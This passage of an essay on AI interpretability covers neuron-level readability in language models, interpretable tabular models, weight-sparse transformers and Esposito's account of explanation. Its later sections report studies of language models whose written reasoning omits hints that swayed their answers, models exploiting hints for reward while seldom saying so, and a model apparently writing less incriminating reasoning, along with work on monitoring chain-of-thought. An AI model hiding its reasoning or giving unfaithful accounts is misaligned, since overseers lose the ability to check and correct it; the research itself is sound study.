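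Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. Neurons in these models can go strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each direction, or "pole", separately. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

He thinks most neurons that look mixed started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might well think it detects unrelated things.

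The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether those responses are part of the same job. Cammarata says the figure is rough and that he included it because early readers wanted a number.

### Removing 92 per cent of the activations

Goodfire published more technical evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the neurons in such a model belong to groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. When the researchers set the least active 92.2 per cent of neurons in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

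For a model with a loss of 3 bits, a rise of 2.9 per cent would lower the typical probability of the right token from 12.5 to 11.8 per cent. That drop is small, but reducing loss takes a lot of compute. In an early scaling law from OpenAI, the loss falls by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in training compute. By that very rough guide, removing the weak activations raises the loss as much as training with a little over 40 per cent less compute would. The autoencoder on GPT-4 raised the loss by more, equivalent to training with 90 per cent less compute.

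The two figures measure different things. The autoencoder replaced activations with a readable list, while Tigges and colleagues kept the exact activations of the surviving neurons, whether or not anyone understood them. Their result shows there may be far fewer activations to explain than people thought, but it doesn't explain them.

Researchers have had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, because even an imprecise description can do well. If a neuron fired only for the Colorado River, the description "Colorado" would score very well, since random text rarely mentions Colorado.

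In their simulation test, which was harder, they removed a neuron's activity, which made the model worse, and then replaced it with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Of the study's tests, this one comes closest to replacing the model with a readable account, and the result is impressive for a description of a few words. But it applies to the neuron's strong activations and to the damage from removing that one neuron. Small errors could add up if researchers replaced hundreds of thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once.

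In another test, a model could use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens. Descriptions that merely summarised old examples would be unlikely to make this possible.

Unlike autoencoder features, neurons are the model's own parts, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a language model's neurons can give as sparse an account as autoencoder features, and had traced circuits through the neurons directly.

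Goodfire has a commercial interest in this research, so independent tests are especially welcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI had talked to Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### What other researchers found in neurons

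The Anthropic Fellows Program produced two studies later in November. In the first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its own activation, to the activations that later layers use. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Someone who looked only at the inputs would think the neuron was mixing religion with computer security, but its effect is the same in both cases.

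Researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times, so this doesn't show that each neuron contributes only one concept.

To read the patterns, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates what concepts an internal pattern represents by averaging its effects over many pieces of text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October warned that some very noisy examples can corrupt this average, and described an improved version of the lens. The 1 per cent figure may change a little as the method improves.

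Shone and Dunlap also studied how a model recalls facts. They usually had to alter many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron held the fact. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to it. A computation can evidently be spread over many parts and still be readable.

Shone and Dunlap's second study tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They picked neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors without any further training. These detectors generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

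The most direct criticism of Goodfire's evidence came from a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model, and ran a similar test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token when the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 per cent.

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number also rose in the other three families of conventional models, though by only 40 per cent in one.

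The critics also found that the 92 per cent figure excludes the neurons in a shared expert, a part of Goodfire's model that runs on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left alone. With those included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. The critics found that ranking all the neurons together would bring this down to 12 per cent, so the model is still fairly sparse by their own measure.

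Their last objection is that a neuron inside an expert may seem to have one clear job partly because the router sends it only certain kinds of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, this sorting explained much of why neurons seemed to have clear jobs. They hadn't yet checked Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed, and they hadn't yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate. Their results limit what people can conclude from the sparsity figure, but don't show that neurons are unreadable.

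### From parts to whole behaviours

Suppose Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron in a large model has a short, accurate description. At twenty words each, descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for one token would total 5.7 million words. Reading them at 238 words a minute would take 400 hours. AI agents can do the reading, but people would then depend on a summary and would need to know what it had left out.

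Accurate descriptions of the parts may also miss what happens when they combine. In the three-neuron lending network, a person reading separate descriptions of the neurons wouldn't learn that a late payment helps the borrower with fifteen-year-old accounts. They would have to work through the numbers or know which borrower to ask about.

The average loss can also hide this kind of problem. A model might perform almost as well on ordinary text without its weak activations, but still depend on them in a rare, very important case.

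Reading parts of a model has nevertheless helped researchers explain some whole behaviours. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in the models. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. For questions this specific, researchers need to read only the parts of the model that changed.

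## Does a model built to be readable work differently or worse?

Studying an existing model gives people a partial account of how it works, and that account can be wrong. Developers can instead train a model to be readable from the start. For predictions from a table of meaningful facts, such as a borrower's payment record, this often reduces accuracy little or not at all. The trade-off is much worse for language, and the readable language models that exist are small.

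### The supposed trade-off

Many researchers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the US defence research agency's call for proposals for more explainable systems, describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning is often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. A chart labelled "notional" in DARPA's slides for the programme plots about a dozen methods by accuracy and explainability.

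In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and the chart depicting it fictional. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units. A fair version would also be hard to draw. If someone compared CART, a 1984 program for building decision trees, with a deep network from 2018, any difference in accuracy might come from the 34 years of progress between them.

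Rudin's claim is mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of late payments. On these, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. One example is this set of rules, which a program called CORELS learned from court data in Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- If the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
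- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 facts about each person. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

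COMPAS is secret but not necessarily complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that three rules can match a long questionnaire, but it doesn't show that they can match a large learned model, or that either the rules or COMPAS is accurate enough for a court to use. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard machine learning and readable models predicted reoffending about equally well.

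Readable models can end up more accurate, because people can use them to find mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team made larger gains by reading the models, finding errors and false assumptions, and preparing the data again.

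### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He nonetheless believed that accurate models usually had to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief, because if there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

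The argument relies on noise, which means the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Suppose a complicated rule perfectly predicts which borrowers would repay if luck played no part, but luck reverses the outcome for 30 per cent of borrowers. The rule is then right 70 per cent of the time. A simple rule that gives the same answer for 95 per cent of borrowers is right about 68 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3). Without luck, the rules would have been right 100 and 95 per cent of the time, so noise cuts the gap from five points to two. The lender also has to learn the complicated rule from past loans, and could easily lose two points by learning it slightly wrong.

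According to Rudin, noise also makes a model's results on its training data a poorer guide to its performance on new data. Developers respond by limiting themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

Simple models can be among the models that fit the data well. Suppose a wiggly curve fits well, and so does every curve close to it. If one of those nearby curves is smooth, then a smooth curve fits well too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a simple model must exist, so developers can know it is worth looking for.

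The argument depends on there being simple functions that come close to the complicated ones, as well as many good models. Whether such functions exist depends on the task. Having many good models isn't enough because a neural network can have countless sets of weights that produce the same behaviour, as the MIPS researchers found, and every one of them may be unreadable.

### How simple is too simple?

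Rudin's idea of a simple model is broader than Breiman's. It includes generalised additive models, or GAMs, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(temperature) + …

The lender's three-coefficient score is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines. If the curves can bend, a model can show risk staying flat until age 50 and then climbing, and a doctor can still look at the curve for age on its own.

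However, an ordinary GAM can't let the effect of one input depend on another, so it couldn't copy the three-neuron lending network, in which a late payment hurts one borrower and helps another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on combinations of many inputs, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

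The amount of performance lost by using a readable model varies a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) compared readable and black-box models on seven tables of data, using a score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. On one table, logistic regression scored 0.70 and the best black box 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored 0.48 and the best black box 0.94, but a decision tree, which is also readable, reached 0.84, so testing only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated the loss. The paper's own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network readable, came within 0.02 of the best black box or beat it on six tables, and trailed by 0.06 on the seventh.

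*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that making a model readable does not in general reduce its accuracy, but that making it extremely small almost always does.

Finding a good short model can also take a lot of computing. CORELS searches for the set of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that rule cuts error by at least one percentage point. Older programs such as CART pick one condition at a time and never check whether a different set would have been better, so they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS can prove that its answer is the best possible, and it took less than a minute on the Florida data. But the number of possible rule sets grows so fast that such searches can become impractical. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen readable methods on 216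 tables and found that those that explicitly searched for sparse models took much longer to train.

### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia study in which a model learned to associate asthma with lower risk began in the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients.

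*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers worried about patterns like the asthma one that nobody had noticed. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, but it was not the obstacle, because they knew several ways to correct it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, for instance, a network might have learned to send them home.

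Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on 14,199 patients from that study. It had a curve for each of 46 inputs, plus ten terms for pairs of inputs, which people can read as heat maps. They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each figure below is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

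| | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model was the most accurate on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. Its pneumonia score dropped by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous measurements with ranges that doctors had drawn up.

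The GAM had learned the asthma pattern, and this time it was visible on a graph. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the original study had missed. The curve for heart rate had such an odd shape that the researchers checked the records. They found that 91 per cent of patients had a rate of zero, apparently because normal rates had not been recorded.

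Black-box models learn such patterns too. In *GAM Changer*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) used the same pneumonia data and found that a GAM's estimated risk dropped suddenly after age 100. Two black-box models had the same drop, but it was harder to detect.

Caruana and colleagues write that a developer can fix the asthma problem by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the model adds its terms together, neither change affects the other terms. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a team that included a physician chose deletion, which gives patients with asthma an average risk. They considered this a cautious first step, since the true risk without intensive care may be above average.

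Neither paper reports how much the asthma repair reduced accuracy. The 2022 team measured the effect of a similar repair, in which they raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000.

Even a larger drop would have been hard to interpret. The asthma pattern was real in the old records, so a model that ignores it should do slightly worse on them but could still be much safer for deciding whom to admit.

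The readmission model is harder to call readable because it has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's risk. For one patient with a 93 per cent chance of returning, the top four were all counts of earlier hospital stays. A doctor can check an explanation like this, and it is faithful because the terms add up to the score. Finding every bad pattern in the model would still take a very long time.

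### Can a simpler model do better somewhere new?

Hospitals often use a model on patients who differ from those in its training data. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that a linear model can beat a more flexible one in such cases, even if the true relationships aren't linear.

Suppose that at one hospital, a certain group of patients has a risk 10 points above what a straight-line rule predicts. A flexible model learns to add the 10 points, while a linear model leaves them out. At a second hospital, the same group is only 4 points above the line. The flexible model is now wrong by 6 points and the linear model by 4. If s is the excess that the flexible model learned and t is the true excess in the new place, their squared errors differ by

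(s − t)² − t² = s² − 2st

For positive s, this is above zero whenever t is less than half of s. Lin and colleagues prove the same thing for averages over all patients. A complex pattern is worth keeping only if at least half of its strength carries over. Limited data can raise this threshold. If estimation error adds 20 more to the flexible model's average squared error than to the linear model's, the pattern in this example has to keep at least 60 per cent of its strength.

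The proof assumes that the mix of patients and the straight-line part of the relationship are the same in both places. The second assumption fails in the asthma case. Asthma is a yes-or-no fact, so its effect belongs to the straight-line part, and the logistic regression of the 1990s, like the other models, learned that asthma lowers risk. Its simplicity made the mistake easy to see and correct but didn't prevent it.

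Developers often miss this kind of failure because they test models on randomly chosen patients from the same hospital. Lin and colleagues recommend setting aside whole hospitals or time periods for testing. They also note that when a complex pattern is stable, leaving it out just makes predictions worse.

### Training a sparse language model

None of these methods produces a readable model that can compete with a large language model. Rudin acknowledges that very complex networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in such problems. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a simpler model's errors can't be put down to chance.

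Building a model to be readable works better for pictures than for text. Predicting the next word is noisy by Rudin's own definition, since "She opened the" can continue in many ways. The likelier reason for the difference is that no known simple function comes close to what a language model computes.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler by training small language models on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and reduced the number over the first half of training, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had just a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading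 one concept over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

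The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a given task, performance on that task collapsed.

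Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The researchers found that it averages over the text instead of counting brackets, so two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among a hundred. They therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they may use a similar method.

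### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If computing were the only expense, the sparse equivalent of a model that costs $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Better methods could reduce the computing needed, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

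The results also come from easy cases. The researchers chose three circuits to explain in detail because these looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. They accept that stronger models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description captures, much as Weinberger suspects.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights instead of circuits. It found that people could explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary models. But the models it tested were also small, so it doesn't show that the method scales.

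Sparse models might be more useful as guides to ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translated each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A second test, on colons, had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest using this method to study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because a readable copy of a whole leading model would cost too much.

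### When readability changes what a model learns

A model built to be readable can perform almost as well as one that isn't when chance limits how well any model can predict, the inputs already have clear meanings, and few of them interact. Developers may still need more time and computing to find the readable model. Its performance suffers much more when a task depends on a great many interacting patterns that nobody has named, as language does.

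A demand for readability can also change the method a model learns, even if its answers stay much the same. In the thesis *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Liao (2024) used one network to generate the weights of others, with a penalty for complexity, for the task of adding up 16 numbers while ignoring their minus signs. The generated networks were much easier to interpret than the messy one that ordinary training produced. Among them, they used three different algorithms, and a training setting affected which one appeared. Developers don't always need a special penalty, though. Cammarata made an image network far more legible with ordinary improvements to its design.

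Concept-bottleneck models are more restricted in what they can learn. Such a model first estimates a list of named concepts, then works out its answer from those estimates alone. A model for chest X-rays might have to estimate whether there is fluid around the lung and whether part of the lung has collapsed before estimating the risk of death. A doctor could correct a wrong estimate and see how the answer changed.

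But the list of concepts may leave out something important. The model then has to do without that information or encode it in its estimates of the other concepts. If it encodes it, the label "fluid around the lung" no longer describes exactly what the number measures. Radiologists at least have a vocabulary for X-rays, but nobody has a complete list of the concepts a general language model needs.

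Training a language model to make its written reasoning look acceptable can make that reasoning less revealing.

People can also change a readable model after training, and they may disagree about how. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, seven data scientists edited a GAM that predicted whether borrowers would repay. The model gave slightly lower scores to people with almost no debt than to people with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such borrowers have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought people shouldn't be penalized for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that people could use the editing tool to add any relationship they liked, whatever the data showed.

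## Can a machine be explained without being transparent? Esposito's answer

The sociologist Elena Esposito thinks a good explanation of a model's decisions doesn't have to reveal the computation behind them. In her view, a lender or a hospital can keep an opaque model as long as something explains its decisions well. She rejects the usual assumption of people who demand readable models, which is that nobody can explain a model's decisions without seeing how it works.

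*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) responds to Weinberger's warning about artificially stupid AI. Esposito agrees that people can't follow the workings of a deep network, but thinks the dilemma comes from confusing transparency with explanation. She treats transparency as a passive property of a mechanism, which lets anyone with enough skill and information see what it does. Explanation requires the system to act, by answering a particular person's request in a way that helps them make sense of a result. Research on reading large models suggests she is too pessimistic about deep networks, but her argument doesn't depend on that pessimism because it is meant to apply to any machine, opaque or not.

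### Luhmann on communication

The argument relies on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He held that a listener hears a speaker's words and forms new thoughts, which depend on the listener's own history and interests. Luhmann denied that any thought passes between them. Most people, by contrast, think of communication as a transfer in which, if all goes well, the listener ends up with at least part of the speaker's thought.

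In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Esposito gives the example of her own article, which she says succeeds if readers use it to produce their own thoughts, which will inevitably differ from hers. In *Answer engines and other communication partners*, Esposito (2026) adds that people have never been able to see into each other's minds, but they still developed writing, print and search engines, all of which connect minds that are black boxes to one another.

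Luhmann divided communication into information, utterance and understanding. *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) applies this division to AI. When a lender explains why it refused a loan, the information is what the lender chooses to report, such as late payments. The utterance is the form the report takes, such as a letter or a chart. Understanding is how the applicant interprets it, which the lender can influence but not control.

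Not everyone will accept this theory. If two people agree to meet at the station at six, it seems odd to deny that they share a thought. But Esposito needs only the weaker claim that an explanation can work even if the listener can't access the process that led to the decision, and this often happens in everyday life.

### From human explanations to machine explanations

Her argument goes roughly like this:

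1. People explain their decisions without revealing their thought processes, let alone the connections between their neurons.
2. Their explanations are reformulations. They describe the decision in a new way that suits what the listener wants to know.
3. An explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or take the discussion further.
4. A machine, or a separate program attached to it, can produce reformulations like this after the machine has made its decision.
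5. Because the explanation comes afterwards, it doesn't affect how the machine decides, so the machine can perform as well as before.

Esposito therefore concludes that AI systems "must learn to communicate" but don't have to become more stupid. They might communicate with a sentence, a few similar cases, a simplified model or a picture highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most. She accepts that the information in the explanation will usually differ from the information the machine used.

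Step 5 is right about a separate program that explains a finished decision. It applies less well to a language model's written reasoning, which the model produces before its answer and may use to reach it. If developers train the model to write that reasoning differently, they may change its answers too.

For Esposito, an explanation succeeds when people can make sense of what the machine communicates, but she acknowledges that they may still use its results badly. A lender could explain an unjust policy clearly enough for every applicant to understand it, and the policy would still be unjust.

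### One refused loan, explained to three people

The three-neuron lending network can serve as a test. It refused an applicant with six-year-old accounts, a debt ratio of 40 per cent and three late payments. The applicant, a loan officer and a regulator all want to know why.

The lender could tell the applicant, "We refused your loan because you had three late payments. With two, we would have approved it." This is true, but the applicant can't undo a late payment. It would be more useful to know that a debt ratio of 36 per cent would also have been enough, or that the accounts only needed to be three months older, since the applicant could then wait and apply again. All three explanations are faithful to the network. Keenan and Sokol argue that there is no one true explanation, only a range of possible selections. Here, the lender's selection affects what the applicant does next.

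The loan officer can overrule the network and needs to know how close the decision was. The output was −0.085, just below the cutoff of zero, and one late payment lowers it by 0.293. If the applicant can show that one of the three payments was late because of a bank error, the officer has a good reason to approve the loan.

The regulator cares about how the lender treats everyone. Late payments raise the output for some borrowers, so the regulator asks whether paying late could ever turn a refusal into an approval. It could not, because a late payment raises the output only when neuron B is at zero, and the output is then always at least 0.2, so the lender approves the loan anyway. But if the lender set interest rates by the output, some borrowers would get a better rate for paying late.

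Esposito is right that these three people need different explanations and that none of them needs to see the weights. But the source of each explanation matters. The lender can find the applicant's and the officer's answers by running the network again with slightly different facts. The regulator's answer came from examining the weights. Running the network on thousands of borrowers might turn up no exceptions, but it would not prove that none existed.

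### A satisfying explanation can be false

Suppose the network also used the applicant's postcode, and the postcode led to the refusal, but the lender's letter mentions only the late payments. The applicant understands the letter, disputes the late payments and perhaps gets one of them struck from the record. This explanation has succeeded by the standard in step 3, even though the applicant has been contesting something that didn't lead to the refusal.

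The main objection to Esposito is that a listener may be able to respond to an explanation even though it is false. She wants explanations to let people "explore, verify, contest" what the machine has done, and they can't do that with a false account. The explanation must therefore be faithful, at least about whatever the listener might want to challenge. This requires much less than full transparency, but someone still has to check the explanation against the model's behaviour. Keenan and Sokol share this worry about methods that explain a model after the fact.

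Researchers have measured how often language models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a sign that the user favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

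These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That is a reason to ignore small differences between models, but the choice of method can't account for a gap of 50 points.

The reliability of a model's account also depends on the kind of hint. The 12 models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion only 53.9 per cent of the time. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

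The result most relevant to Esposito comes from Young, whose keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap further. Young takes the gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A keyword search can't establish that, because short answers naturally leave things out and mentioning a hint isn't the same as admitting its effect. Still, the answer is the part addressed to the user, and someone who read only that would usually not learn about the hint.

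Written reasoning can still be useful despite these omissions. A planted hint in a multiple-choice question is an unusual situation, and reasoning that omits the hint may still report other steps correctly. Monitoring for misbehaviour can also work with an incomplete account, as long as the account tends to contain signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

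### Newer models write less of it down

Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Constantin (September 2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in a code within ordinary text. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

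In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that got better at predicting text during initial training also got better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Training by trial and reward, or on text produced by other models, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

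Esposito might not see this as a loss, since people keep their thoughts private too. But when a model writes out its reasoning, people can compare that reasoning with the explanation it gives them. Without the written reasoning, they have to rely more on the explanation, or on tools that read the model's activations.

How AI systems "learn to communicate" also matters. If developers reward explanations that satisfy users, a model may learn to give convincing explanations whether or not they are faithful. Some kinds of training do little to encourage candour. Young reports that when training led models in Chen and colleagues' study to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases. Developers could instead reward explanations that help people predict what the model will do with new inputs, which would at least penalise some false explanations.

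### Do people hold machines to a double standard?

Esposito answers the demand for faithfulness by arguing that people expect an algorithm to reveal the process behind its conclusion but accept descriptions and rationalisations from one another. She cites a 2018 paper in which Zerilli and colleagues ask whether this is a double standard, and she thinks we should abandon it. A bank manager who refuses a loan can't list everything that influenced the decision either, and we don't expect to examine the manager's brain to find out.

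Human explanations are unreliable. The business students who graded imaginary lecturers wrote down rules that predicted the grades they gave less accurately than a simple formula did. If a machine had produced those rules, people might have called them unfaithful and refused to use them.

But there are reasons to ask more of a machine. A bank manager with an odd prejudice affects the customers of one branch, while a widely used model can repeat the same mistake in every application it handles. A lifetime of experience with human motives helps people guess when a manager is making excuses. They have much less experience with neural networks, and what they know about people may mislead them. Machines are also easier to test. A lender can rerun an application a thousand times with different postcodes, whereas a manager who is asked to reconsider will remember the first decision.

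When a lot is at stake, people check each other's explanations against other evidence. If an employer gives a reason for rejecting a candidate, and the candidate suspects discrimination, a court can look at emails, question witnesses and compare the employer's treatment of other candidates. None of this requires access to the employer's neurons, so Esposito is right that people manage without that kind of transparency. But they rely on these checks instead, and treating machines the same way would mean checking their explanations too.

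### Explanation as a conversation

Keenan and Sokol develop her view into advice for designers. Most explanation tools give a single account, though a designer can't know in advance which account a given person will find useful. Keenan and Sokol want tools that let people steer the explanation and challenge it. They note that a partial version has been built for contrastive explanations, where users can choose which facts to vary. The refused applicant could use such a tool to ask about the debt ratio instead of the late payments.

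They also warn that any explanation, accurate or not, changes how people think about the system. Someone may wrongly apply an explanation of one output to others. The borrower with fifteen-year-old accounts would make this mistake by relying on the refused applicant's letter. People would be less likely to make it if they could ask about their own cases.

Esposito regards language models as communication partners, but Keenan and Sokol think a computer can only simulate communication, because it doesn't understand anything and can't change its mind in response to an objection. When they wrote, few explanation tools could hold a conversation. Chatbots now do so easily, which removes much of the practical difficulty. But a chatbot that explains a lender's network can answer every follow-up question fluently without consulting the network, so its answers need some connection to it.

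Their other main point is that understanding doesn't happen only in one person's head. A doctor who sees a prediction on a screen works within a hospital's procedures and divisions of responsibility. They describe a study of Sepsis Watch, a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors wanted to know what caused its predictions, but the model was uninterpretable, so the developers focused on showing that it worked within the hospital's existing relationships. Doctors trust a blood test without knowing how the machine works, because a manufacturer, a certification body and a technician have each taken responsibility for part of it.

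The blood test is a good example of users trusting a machine that isn't transparent to them, but engineers and chemists still know how it works. Certification of a large neural network would have to depend much more on testing. Keenan and Sokol accept that prohibiting opaque models may be right where a decision is unacceptable unless people understand it, and they credit Rudin with making this case forcefully.

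### Legal reasons and technical explanations

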